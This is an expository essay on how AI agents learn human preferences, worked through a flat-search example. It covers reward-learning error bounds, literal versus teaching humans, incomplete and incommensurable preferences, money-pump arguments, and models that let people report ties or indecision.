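Rewarding progress can be harmless. A method from 1999, which the paper cites, rewards an agent for moving to a better state and takes that reward back when it moves to a worse one. Staying put brings no extra reward, so the best policy doesn't change. In theory, it is also safe to reward an action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. Signing the lease has an advantage of 0 and another week of viewings has an advantage of −1.97, so an agent that maximised advantage would sign. But in experiments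 by Knox and colleagues that the paper discusses, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated advantage.

### When the loss stays in proportion

The loss in the moving example is not out of proportion to the error in points, because the size of the error limits the size of the loss. Suppose an agent's learned scores are never more than h points too high in any state, and never more than l points too low. The same limits apply to the average score of any policy. The agent may overrate the policy it picks by up to h and underrate the best one by up to l, so it loses at most h + l points per step compared with the best policy.

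With a 3% share of value, the score for a search week is 2.94 points too high and the score for moving in is 0.03 too low. The bound on the loss is 2.97 points a week, and the actual loss is 1.97. An error of three points is large here because the prize of 100 comes only once in about two years, so the principal can gain at most 0.97 points a week on average. To tell whether an error is small, a designer has to compare it with that average gain, not with the highest score.

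The bound starts from errors in the scores, and the size of those errors depends on how the agent turns choices into scores. Some wrong assumptions hardly matter. Because answers determine only the product of b and the lead, an agent that assumes b is 3 when it is really 1 infers leads that are a third of their true size, but it still ranks all the flats correctly. The error matters only when the agent compares a lead with something it measures separately. If the better flat leads by one point and switching to it takes half a point of effort, the agent will wrongly advise against switching.

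Other small errors matter a lot when the principal almost always chooses the same option. For example, a principal might follow the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1 but also tap the wrong photograph once in 200 answers, without the agent knowing.

| True lead | Answers against the better flat, without slips | With slips | Lead that the agent infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.16% | 4.4 |
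| 10 | 0.005% | 0.50% | 5.3 |

The slips change the answers by half a percentage point at most, but they cut the largest inferred lead almost in half. This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at large leads, which also makes those leads slow to measure. A tiny error in the share of answers produces an error in the inferred lead that is about 5 times as large when the lead is one point, and about 22,000 times as large when it is ten. So the error in the inferred lead stays in proportion to the error in the answers as long as the principal sometimes picks each option.

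That applies only to small errors in the model. If the agent misunderstands why the person wavers, for instance by treating a learner's guesses as settled preferences, the model's errors may be large from the start.

### Is the principal choosing or teaching?

A person who knows the agent is watching may choose partly to inform it, as the maker of paperclips and staples did in the assistance game. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for the agent to mistake an ordinary choice for an attempt to teach it, or the reverse.

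In one illustration, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. A "literal" person, who is trying to get somewhere, uses either surface equally often if the grass is allowed. A "pedagogic" person, who is trying to teach the robot, always walks on the grass if it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees someone keep to the pavement. It lowers the probability to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching.

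If the person is teaching and the robot treats their action as an ordinary choice, its belief will be too weak but will point in the right direction. The opposite mistake can leave the robot certain of something false. For example, a person who isn't teaching keeps to the pavement half the time even when walking on the grass is allowed, and a robot that takes this as a lesson can wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

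Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any game in which the human and robot share a payoff. They define a literal robot as one that responds in the best possible way to a literal human, a pedagogic human as one who does at least as well as the literal human when paired with the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot as one that responds in the best possible way to the pedagogic human. The proof compares pairs:

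- With a pedagogic human, the literal robot does at least as well as it does with a literal human, because the pedagogic human has adapted to it.
- With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot, because it is the best response to that human.

A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human. The best pair is still a pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot, which is why other researchers had recommended building pedagogic robots.

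Data from real people weaken the case for that recommendation. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. In one condition, participants were rewarded only for their own score. In the other, they also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing their route. The robot had to infer from each route which of three colours were dangerous. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with those who were teaching. But even with participants who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly.

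Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't always teach as the model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This doesn't explain the whole result, since the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

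A person who is unsure what they want is even less likely to fit the pedagogic model, because they would have to know their goal to pick the choice that best conveys it. If they view a noisy flat to find out whether they mind noise, an agent that assumes they are teaching it may conclude that they are telling it to look for noisy flats.

A more accurate model of behaviour won't necessarily correct the agent's misreadings, because Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict choices better and still be worse for inferring goals. Their proof uses nine observations, which can be pictured as nine people each choosing a flat. Of the three who care most about rent, two take the cheapest flat and one takes a compromise. Of the six who care most about their commute, two take the compromise and four take the nearest flat. Model 1 reproduces these proportions exactly. Model 2 is right about the first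 group but reverses the proportions for the second, predicting that two thirds take the compromise. Model 1 gives the nine choices four times the probability that Model 2 does.

The agent then has to guess the goal of someone who took the compromise, starting from even odds. Under model 1, both groups take the compromise a third of the time, so the agent stays at 50%. Under model 2, the agent puts the probability that the person is commute-minded at two thirds. That is the true share among the three people who took the compromise, so model 2 gives the better inference even though it is the worse predictor.

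This happens because the agent starts with the wrong assumption that the groups are equal in size. Two thirds of the nine people are commute-minded, and the error in model 2 happens to offset that assumption. If the agent started from the true proportions, model 1 would give the correct two thirds and model 2 would overshoot to 80%.

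## What if the person has no settled preference to learn?

An agent that tries to work out whether someone cares more about rent or about their commute assumes that one matters more to them. For some people neither does, and they still have no preference between two flats after viewing both, trying both commutes and doing the sums.

Someone with incomplete preferences may have nothing left to discover, unlike someone who is unsure about living above a bar because they have never done it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would have been just as hard if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

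### The small-improvement argument

If a person is torn between flats A and B, an agent can test whether they find the two exactly equal by offering ten euros off A. The person surely prefers the cheaper A to A at its original price, so if they had found the flats equal, they would now prefer A to B. If they are still torn, they didn't find the flats equal, and since they didn't prefer either one, they had no ranking of the pair.

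Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version of the argument, comparing careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved career in law still doesn't seem better than the one as a clarinettist. The argument appeared earlier in economics, where Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

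The argument rules out indifference, but the principal may still be ignorant of their own preference. They may have an exact rate at which they would trade rent for time, and know only that it lies between 50 and 200 euros a month for every ten minutes. B costs 100 euros more than A for each ten minutes it saves, so they can't tell which flat they would prefer, and a ten-euro discount wouldn't settle it. Wang mentions but rejects the minority view that all hard choices come from this kind of ignorance.

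Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test also can't distinguish a missing ranking from a vague one. If "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, it may be neither true nor false that A is the better flat. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be comparable, in a fourth relation she calls being "on a par".

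An agent can ignore some of these distinctions. If the ranking is vague, or the flats are on a par, no further fact about the flats will settle the choice. If the principal merely doesn't know their own rate, a trial week in each flat might settle it. If the principal is still torn after trying both, the agent has some evidence that ignorance isn't the problem, although someone who believes in hidden rates could always reply that two weeks weren't enough.

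### One person, several reward functions

Standard utility theory assumes that a person ranks every pair of options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. This assumption is called completeness. Together with transitivity and two axioms about gambles, it guarantees that a single function can represent the person's preferences.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops this requirement. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one theorem was false as stated but holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as they do in the flat example below. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms, given a technical condition on the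 possible outcomes. The person likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an average score. When the functions disagree about which scores higher, the person has no ranking of X and Y.

In the flat search, the set could contain the two weightings used earlier. The rent-minded function subtracts 1 point per 100 euros and 0.5 points per ten minutes, and the commute-minded function subtracts 0.5 points per 100 euros and 1 point per ten minutes. Both now describe a single principal who can see the choice either way, whereas before they described two possible principals and the agent had to find out which one it was serving. Flats D and E join A and B on the shortlist, and all four are quiet.

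| Flat | Rent | Commute | Rent-minded score | Commute-minded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 euros | 40 minutes | −11.0 | −8.5 |
| B | 1,100 euros | 20 minutes | −12.0 | −7.5 |
| D | 850 euros | 60 minutes | −11.5 | −10.25 |
| E | 1,020 euros | 30 minutes | −11.7 | −8.1 |

Both functions score A above D, so the principal prefers A to D. The functions rank the other five pairs differently, so those pairs stay unranked no matter how many questions the agent asks.

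Ten minutes saved is worth 50 euros a month under the rent-minded function and 200 under the commute-minded one. The two functions therefore rank a pair of flats differently whenever the nearer flat costs between 50 and 200 euros a month more for each ten minutes it saves. A costs only 25 euros more than D for each ten minutes saved, so both functions favour A. B costs 100 euros more than A for each ten minutes saved, so the functions rank those two differently. A's rent could fall almost to 700 euros or rise almost to 1,000 before the principal had a preference between A and B, so a ten-euro change makes no difference.

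When both functions rank two options the same way, any weighted average of the functions does too, so adding that average to the set wouldn't change any ranking. The two functions therefore represent every exchange rate from 50 to 200 euros. This is also why the set can be unique only in a qualified sense, which Dubra and colleagues define.

### What more questions can't settle

The agent now has to learn a range instead of a number, which takes more answers. If it considers 32 possible exchange rates, finding the right one takes at least five yes-or-no questions. Those rates form 528 possible ranges, so finding the right range takes at least ten. The agent also has to ask something like "Would you definitely take B?", because "A or B?" forces the principal to name a flat even when they have no preference.

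With enough good answers, the agent could become certain that the range runs from 50 to 200 euros. It would then have no uncertainty left about the principal, but five of the six pairs would still be unranked.

An agent that fits a single reward function can't reach that conclusion. Suppose it asks about pairs in which the nearer flat saves ten minutes and the extra rent is spread evenly between 0 and 250 euros. The principal takes the nearer flat when the extra rent is below 50 euros, takes the cheaper one when it's above 200, and tosses a coin in between. A Bradley-Terry model will estimate an exchange rate of 125 euros for the ten minutes, and the uncertainty around that estimate will shrink with every answer. The agent will then rank B above A. If it had left out the questions above 200 euros, it would have estimated a higher rate, so the ranking it invents depends partly on which questions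 it asked.

The model does no better if it gives each flat its own score instead of using weights. Suppose the agent asks equally often about three pairs: A against B, A with the ten-euro discount against B, and discounted A against the original A. The principal chooses at random, with equal odds, in the first two pairs and always takes the discounted A in the third. No set of scores fits these answers. The best Bradley-Terry fit, with b set to 1, places the discounted A 0.76 points above B and B 0.76 points above the original A. It therefore predicts that the principal will choose the discounted A over B 68% of the time instead of the true 50%, and no amount of data will correct this error.

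The harm is limited, because as long as the agent's rate is between 50 and 200 euros, it will never pick a flat when the principal prefers another on the list. But within the disputed range, it will always lean the same way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) worry about this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A system that treats one career as best may reliably steer someone towards it before they have formed a preference. With flats, the principal might never learn that a cheaper one was just as defensible.

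### Can current agents recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that AI agents can't represent the absence of a settled preference, because their designers build them to optimise. One of the two usual ways to handle several objectives at once is to combine them into a weighted sum, as a self-driving car's planning software does with safety, comfort and progress. A weighted sum always ranks the options or scores them as equal, so it can't express the absence of a ranking.

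The other is to list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, known as the Pareto front. Wang describes a study of liver allocation that did this for hundreds of possible policies and left the final choice to policymakers. But options on the front aren't always hard to rank. All four flats are on it, yet the principal definitely prefers A to D, which is there because it has the lowest rent. Flats that the principal finds exactly equal would be on it too.

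A language model can call a decision difficult, but Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, since the model is predicting text and has no stake in the options. Measuring how evenly the model spreads its probability between answers doesn't help either, because an even spread could also come from uncertainty or a tie. Developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but Wang doubts they could collect the data, because most people don't distinguish "I have no ranking" from "I don't know" or "they're the same".

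Choices alone provide slightly more evidence than Wang allows. If the principal tosses a coin whenever they have no ranking, they will choose flat A about half the time even as its rent rises from 710 to 990 euros, whereas an ordinary preference would change how often they choose it. But a principal who breaks every tie by taking the cheaper flat will appear to care about rent, and repeating the question won't reveal that they are only breaking ties.

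Wang proposes to remedy this with an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. The agent has a preference if all the models rank the same option highest, and faces a hard choice if they disagree. The ensemble implements the set of utility functions in software. It passes the small-improvement test, because a ten-euro discount won't bring the models that give more weight to rent into agreement with those that give more weight to the commute. Since each model is an ordinary optimiser, the limitation Wang identifies applies to agents with a single reward function, not to optimisation in general.

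Wang proposes the ensemble but doesn't test it. Someone would still have to choose the weights. Models trained on too little data also disagree, so the agent would need a way to tell whether a disagreement comes from having too few answers or from the principal's own uncertainty. An ensemble also draws sharp boundaries, at 700 and 1,000 euros in the example, where a real person's certainty probably fades gradually.

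Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, which any single utility function could only approximate. They suggest replacing single scores with vectors or intervals, and modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options against each of their own values, then weighs those values against each other as far as they can, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked.

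They think a single reward function is good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade quality against price. Whether one is good enough for a flat search depends on how much of the principal's life the choice will affect. For assistants that work across many parts of a person's life, they propose aiming at the standards of a good assistant instead of the person's preferences. Wang replies that those standards can conflict in the same way, for example when being helpful and being cautious call for different actions and nothing fixes their relative weight.

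### The case for completing the preferences anyway

The best-known argument for completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences can cost them money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) presents it as a pair of trades. Suppose the principal has reserved A at 900 euros a month, and a broker offers to swap it for B. The principal doesn't prefer A to B, so the swap seems acceptable. The broker then offers to swap B for A at 910 euros. The principal doesn't prefer B to A at that price, so this swap seems acceptable too. After both swaps, they are paying ten euros a month more for the flat they started with.

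Knowing about both offers in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the principal can't predict how they will respond to the second. The broker could also keep going, offering B at 1,110 euros, then A at 920, then B at 1,120, and so on. The difference in rent would stay within the disputed range, so the principal's preferences alone would never give them a reason to stop.

Gustafsson admits that this is a poor way to make money. The principal need not accept the second swap, so the broker may end up having only exchanged one flat for another. But he holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He argues that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, yet someone with gaps in their preferences seems free to make each choice in this series.

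This argument needs a theorem showing that agents who don't maximise a single utility function are liable to make choices that leave them worse off than an available alternative. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any such theorem exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that such an agent can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. The principal gave up A at 900 euros, so they refuse A at 910 and keep B. They never have to act against a preference, because they didn't prefer A at 910 to B.

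A principal whose rule was to swap only for something they strictly prefer would also escape the broker. But if the second offer were A at 890 euros, they would miss the discount because they would never have made the first swap.

Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind by appealing to decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that can still be reached. Two people holding B might both be offered A at 910 euros. Under the rule, one is allowed to accept and the other is not, just because the other once had A at 900 euros. Gustafsson finds this unacceptable, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count the rule's success as a reason to doubt separability.

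Another answer is that the rule implicitly introduces a ranking. Once the principal has swapped A for B, they refuse anything worse than A, much as they would if they rated B at least as highly as A. The more offers they turn down, the more they behave like someone with complete preferences. But this depends on the order of the offers, so two people with the same gaps in their preferences could end up acting on different rankings.

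Gaps in a person's preferences may also cause trouble when the options are gambles. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory will violate transitivity if it combines incomplete preferences with the principle that, when one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. A person could then prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z, which the paper considers a more serious route to a money pump than incompleteness itself.

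The protective rule is easy for an AI agent to follow, since it only has to keep a list of the flats it has declined. The agent can learn little from the money-pump argument about what the principal wants. If Gustafsson is right, the principal has a reason to settle on an exchange rate, but the agent can't use the argument to choose one, because any rate from 50 to 200 euros would stop the broker equally well.

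### Choosing from an unranked shortlist

The agent may still have to sign a lease. The most cautious approach is to exclude only what the principal definitely wouldn't choose. Gustafsson's Maximization Rule permits any option unless the principal prefers another available one. It removes D, because the principal prefers A to D, and keeps A, B and E.

A stricter version keeps only flats that come first under at least one function. This also removes E, a compromise that costs slightly too much to be the best of the four at any exchange rate from 50 to 200 euros. Someone undecided might still like a flat that is never far from the best, but neither version takes this into account.

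To minimise the largest regret, the agent calculates how far each flat falls short of the best one under each function, then picks the flat whose worst shortfall is smallest.

| Flat | Shortfall by the rent-minded function | Shortfall by the commute-minded function | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

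Under this rule the agent picks E, but the rule treats a point under one function as equal to a point under the other, and nothing in the principal's preferences supports that. Doubling every rent-minded score would leave the rankings unchanged, but E's largest shortfall would rise to 1.4 and the agent would pick A. The choice can also depend on flats the agent doesn't take. If a flat next to the office came up for 1,250 euros, the agent would switch from E to B.

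These rules also differ in how much of the principal's decision they leave open. The first rule leaves three flats, so the agent has to pick one at random or hand the choice back. Wang considers a random pick appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the student's. Handing the choice back isn't always possible. A self-driving car, for example, can't consult its passenger about every manoeuvre. A flat search usually leaves time to ask, but whether asking is worth the delay depends on what the principal would do with the choice.

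Wang adds that an agent might resolve a hard choice as people sometimes do, by deliberating until it has a preference. The agent would need to be able to revise its own objectives. Wang thinks current systems can't do this in the way people can, and it could be dangerous if they learned to. In the flat search, the agent would also be deciding how much an hour of the principal's day is worth. If the agent instead sends the principal A, B and E, leaves out D, and explains that the choice depends on whether ten minutes a day are worth about 100 euros a month, the principal can do the deliberating themselves.

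## Does it help to let people say that they are undecided?

The agent could have found out sooner that the principal was torn between A and B if its questions had let the principal say so, but most preference questions don't. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns no probability to "I can't decide", because the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to one. Chatbot training usually relies on the same formula, and the version in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) has no term for a tie.

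When people can't say that they are undecided, they have to pick an option anyway. The harm this does depends on how they pick and on how the agent would have used an "undecided" answer.

### Adding ties

Statisticians added a third answer more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, uses a threshold t. With b set to 1 and flat A leading by d points, it gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − d))

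P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(t + d))

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. At t = 0 there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. At t = 1, the rent-minded principal, for whom A leads by one point, picks A 50% of the time, picks B 12% of the time and calls it a tie 38% of the time. If A led by five points, they would call it a tie less than 2% of the time. Davidson's model, from 1970, gives the tie a weight of its own, and also makes ties most likely when the scores are level.

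The two models predict different effects if the agent discards the ties. In Davidson's model, the remaining answers still follow Bradley-Terry, so the agent loses data but isn't misled. In Rao and Kupper's model, when A's true lead is 1 point, the remaining answers favour A by 81 to 19 instead of the 73 to 27 that Bradley-Terry predicts, so the agent infers a lead of 1.4 points.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into language-model training. Each pair of responses is labeled as a win for one of them or a tie. Training widens the gap between their scores after a win and narrows it after a tie. Narrowing the gap is right if the person found the responses equally good. But if the person was torn, a small improvement to one response would then lead the agent to prefer it while the person remained undecided.

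### What people mean when they flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested whether people who say they are undecided see the options as equal. Participants saw 15 pairs of invented patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependent children. The two patients in each pair needed the same kidney. One group of 60 participants had to pick a patient. A second group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers.

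If people flip a coin only when two patients seem equal to them, their choices in those cases should split evenly when there is no coin. In the group without the coin, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group with it, the popular patient got 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient and 89% if flips are left out, and neither figure matches the 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the popular patient when there was no coin. Many of these people therefore did lean one way, but not strongly enough to act on it when they could flip a coin instead. The significance tests treat all 1,830 answers as independent, although each person gave 15, so the reported p-values (below 0.01) overstate the evidence.

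McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, 54 of 60 picked the lighter drinker, which a Bradley-Terry model would fit as a lead of about 2.2 points. When people could flip a coin instead, 35 of 62 did. If nothing else separates two options, a trivial reason can settle a forced choice, and an agent that sees only the near-unanimous votes will infer that the reason was a strong one.

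A larger study gave each participant 40 random pairs of patients. Of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin, 26 never used it. For the other 106, the researchers compared five explanations of when a person is undecided. In each explanation, "undecided" has a score that competes with the scores for the two patients. The table restates the explanations using flats instead of patients.

| When the person is undecided | In the flat search | Participants it fitted best |
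|---|---|---|
| The options are nearly equal in value | A and B seem about as good as each other | 29 |
| The options differ greatly in value | One flat is far better | 11 |
| Neither option is good enough | Both flats are damp | 8 |
| Both options are good | Both flats are lovely | 22 |
| Neither option is better in every respect | One is cheaper, the other is closer | 0 |

A neural network was the best fit for 30 of the remaining participants, and simple baselines were the best fit for six. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers everyone, but the data can't reliably show which one applies to a given person. The researchers fitted the models to 20 of each person's answers and tested them on the other 20. For the median participant, the best of the five models gave each new answer a typical probability of about 44%, compared with 41% for a standard choice model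 and 33% for guessing. The last row of the table is only one way to model conflict, so its failure doesn't mean that nobody was torn.

The two explanations based on differences in value also predicted forced answers better than the standard model did. This may be because their formulas count every lead in value twice. The fitting procedure kept all weights between −1 and 1, so the doubling let these explanations describe people whose answers were more consistent than the standard model allowed.

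### Total evidence and net evidence

A principal who says "undecided" may be indifferent, because little favours either flat, or conflicted, because strong reasons favour each. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, derive both from one model. It assumes that a person has several priorities, with weights that add up to one. In any comparison, each priority favours one option by an amount between 0 and 1, or favours neither. The model multiplies each amount by the priority's weight and adds up the results separately for each option. The sum of the two totals is the total evidence, r, and the difference between them is the net evidence, κ (kappa).

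Two thresholds, τr and τκ, then determine the person's state:

- If r is below τr, they are indifferent.
- If r is at least τr and κ, in either direction, is at least τκ × r, they have a decisive preference.
- If r is at least τr but κ is smaller than that, they are in conflict.

Suppose that rents in the flat search vary by up to 500 euros and commutes by up to 50 minutes, and that each difference is scored as a fraction of its range. The principal gives rent a weight of 0.45, commuting 0.40 and quiet 0.15. Flat A is 200 euros cheaper, so it scores 0.4 better on rent. Flat B has a commute 20 minutes shorter, so it scores 0.4 better on commuting. Both flats are on quiet streets.

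Support for A = 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18

Support for B = 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16

The total evidence is 0.34 and the net evidence, κ, is 0.02. With both thresholds at 0.25, the total evidence is too high for the principal to be indifferent, but κ would have to reach 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.085 for them to decide. The principal is therefore in conflict. A ten-euro discount on A raises κ only to 0.029, and they would remain in conflict until the discount reached about 96 euros.

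The model handles the discount itself less well. Anyone would prefer flat A at 890 euros to the same flat at 900, but that comparison has a total evidence of only 0.009, so the model classes the principal as indifferent. With these numbers, it would do the same for any discount of up to 277 euros on the same flat. A lower threshold would shrink that range, but with any threshold above zero, the model would still miss some improvements that nobody would turn down.

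Flanigan and Si add noise to the boundary between decision and conflict. With the noise level they use, the principal in the example reports conflict 40% of the time, picks A 34% and B 26%. Apart from indifference, the resulting model uses Rao and Kupper's formula with a threshold that grows with the total evidence. Indecision is therefore more likely between two flats that differ a lot in opposite ways than between two that hardly differ. If both thresholds are zero, indecision is impossible and the person's answers follow a Bradley-Terry model.

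### What forced answers do to the agent

To see what happens when people are indecisive but have to choose, Flanigan and Si simulated an agent that learned how much weight a person gave to each of five known features. They ran the simulation for 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights, with both thresholds at 0.25. The agent chose its own questions, assumed that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, and stopped when its estimates settled. The simulated people did follow that model when they had a decisive preference, and otherwise used one of three habits.

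| Habit when indecisive | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the option most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst of five options, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest gap any single decision could have. The errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible error, and their direction matched people's habits. People who fell back on their most important priority led the agent to give that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Those who picked the option most like themselves pulled the weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

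The average losses are small because wrong weights usually still pick the best option or one nearly as good. The worst case requires an unusual choice. Suppose forced answers lead the agent to estimate weights of 0.60 for rent, 0.30 for commuting and 0.10 for quiet, when the true weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, an error of 15% of the maximum. The agent then compares a noisy, distant flat with one that is better by the full span on both commuting and quiet but costs slightly over 333 euros more. It picks the cheaper flat, and the principal loses about 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible gap.

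Flanigan and Si found their worst cases by calculating which pair of options would do the most harm, so the figures don't indicate how often such a pair would come up. By this measure, forced questions pose little risk to a principal who wants help with one ordinary flat search, but more to one who wants to check the agent's weights or give it a decision unlike those it has seen.

### Why "undecided" is informative

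When the principal values two options almost equally, forcing them to choose gives the agent little information about the principal's weights. If the principal can say that the choice is close, the agent learns that those weights lie near the point where the two options balance.

For example, suppose only rent and commuting matter, and the agent considers every weight on rent from 0 to 1 equally likely. It asks about A and B, whose differences in rent and commuting are the same size. With τκ at 0.25 and no noise, the principal picks A if the weight on rent is at least 0.625, picks B if it is at most 0.375, and is in conflict in between. A decisive answer cuts the range of possible weights to 0.375 of its original width, which provides 1.42 bits. "Undecided" cuts it to 0.25, which provides 2 bits. On average, the question provides 1.56 bits. A forced answer provides 1 bit if the principal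 always picks the option they lean towards, however slightly, and 0.75 bits if they choose at random when in conflict.

The advantage disappears if the principal is undecided about nearly everything. When τκ is 0.8, the principal is in conflict for any weight between 0.1 and 0.9, and the same question provides only 0.92 bits on average.

Flanigan and Si found the same pattern in a second set of simulations, in which the agent knew how people became indecisive and could use their reports of being undecided. They compared this agent with two others. One received ideal forced answers, from people who follow Bradley-Terry on every question, and the other discarded every undecided answer. The table gives the results with both thresholds at 0.4. The weight error is the sum of the errors in the five weights and can be at most 2.

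| What the agent received | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive and undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Decisive answers only, with undecided ones dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The agent that used indecision needed only about 25 questions to bring its weight error below 0.05. It learned almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. Dropping undecided answers did worst because it leaves only the questions on which the person had a clear view, and an agent that treats those as typical may never reach the right weights. In 2024, Liu and others had reached a similar conclusion about ties in language-model training. With both thresholds at 0.8, however, the ideal forced answers came out ahead.

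The agent learned at almost the same speed whether people could report indifference and conflict separately or had only a single "undecided" button. Flanigan and Si still see a use for the distinction, because the agent can choose freely where the principal is indifferent but should expect a difficult trade-off where the principal is conflicted.

### Would it work with real people?

The people in these simulations were modeled by equations and reported indifference without error. They said "indifferent" exactly when their total evidence was below the threshold, because the noise affects only the boundary between decision and conflict. Each such report therefore gives the agent error-free information about the weights, while forced answers contain errors. Some of the gain from allowing reports of indifference may come from this accuracy, which Flanigan and Si preserved even when they tested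 agents that didn't know the form of the noise.

Reports of being undecided were also common. The features took random values between 0 and 1, and if one feature had all the weight, the two options would differ by less than a threshold of 0.4 in 64% of randomly drawn comparisons. A principal is unlikely to be indifferent between most pairs of flats, so the results at lower thresholds are probably a better guide to a flat search.

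Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might also press "undecided" to avoid thinking. McElfresh and colleagues suspect that some of their participants flipped a coin to avoid a hard decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. In the example with rent and commuting, suppose the principal says "undecided" to 30% of questions without looking at them. If the agent knows this, each question still provides 0.86 bits. Without the button, the same person might answer those questions at random. Even if they followed their slightest lean on the rest, each answer would then provide only 0.39 bits, so laziness is not a reason to remove the button.

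A careless report of indifference does more damage if the agent treats every report as true. In Flanigan and Si's model, a report of indifference has zero probability when the total evidence is above the threshold, so one careless report can make the agent permanently rule out the true weights. An agent that deals with people would have to allow for some false reports, which would slow its learning.

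The agent in the simulations also knew every feature that mattered. If the principal hesitates over B because an old friend lives next door to A, an agent with no feature for friends will explain the hesitation by adjusting the weights on rent and commuting. The simulated agent also sought out a mixture of questions that people could and couldn't decide, and Flanigan and Si expect smaller gains when the questions are random or come from an existing data set.

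There is some evidence that people can notice and express indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts kidney dilemmas to language models, describes hesitation as pervasive in the earlier studies of people. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing, in 20 interviews in which people each talked through three kidney choices. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on two or more of the three choices in eight. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But people also hedge when they have made up their minds, and those who voice indecision in an interview may not report it accurately with an "undecided" button. None of these studies tested whether an agent taught with such reports chose better for the people who gave them.

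### Priorities that no single comparison reveals

Some priorities concern a whole series of decisions, and Flanigan and Si prove that an agent can fail to learn them however many comparisons it asks for. Their example is dividing two goods between two people. The same arithmetic applies if the agent plans two weekends for the principal, each spent visiting either the principal's parents or their partner's. The principal gives a weight of 0.9 to treating the families evenly, scored as 1 if each family gets a visit and 0 otherwise, and a weight of 0.1 to seeing their own parents, scored as the share of visits that go to those parents. Visiting each family once is worth 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

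The agent asks which family to visit on the first weekend. If the second weekend goes to the partner's parents, evenness is a reason to spend the first with the principal's own, and vice versa. Flanigan and Si assume that someone answering a question about one decision has to combine all the possible outcomes of the others, and here the two possibilities for the second weekend cancel exactly. The answers therefore reflect only the small preference for the principal's own parents. The agent concludes that nothing else matters and books both weekends with those parents, which is worth 0.10.

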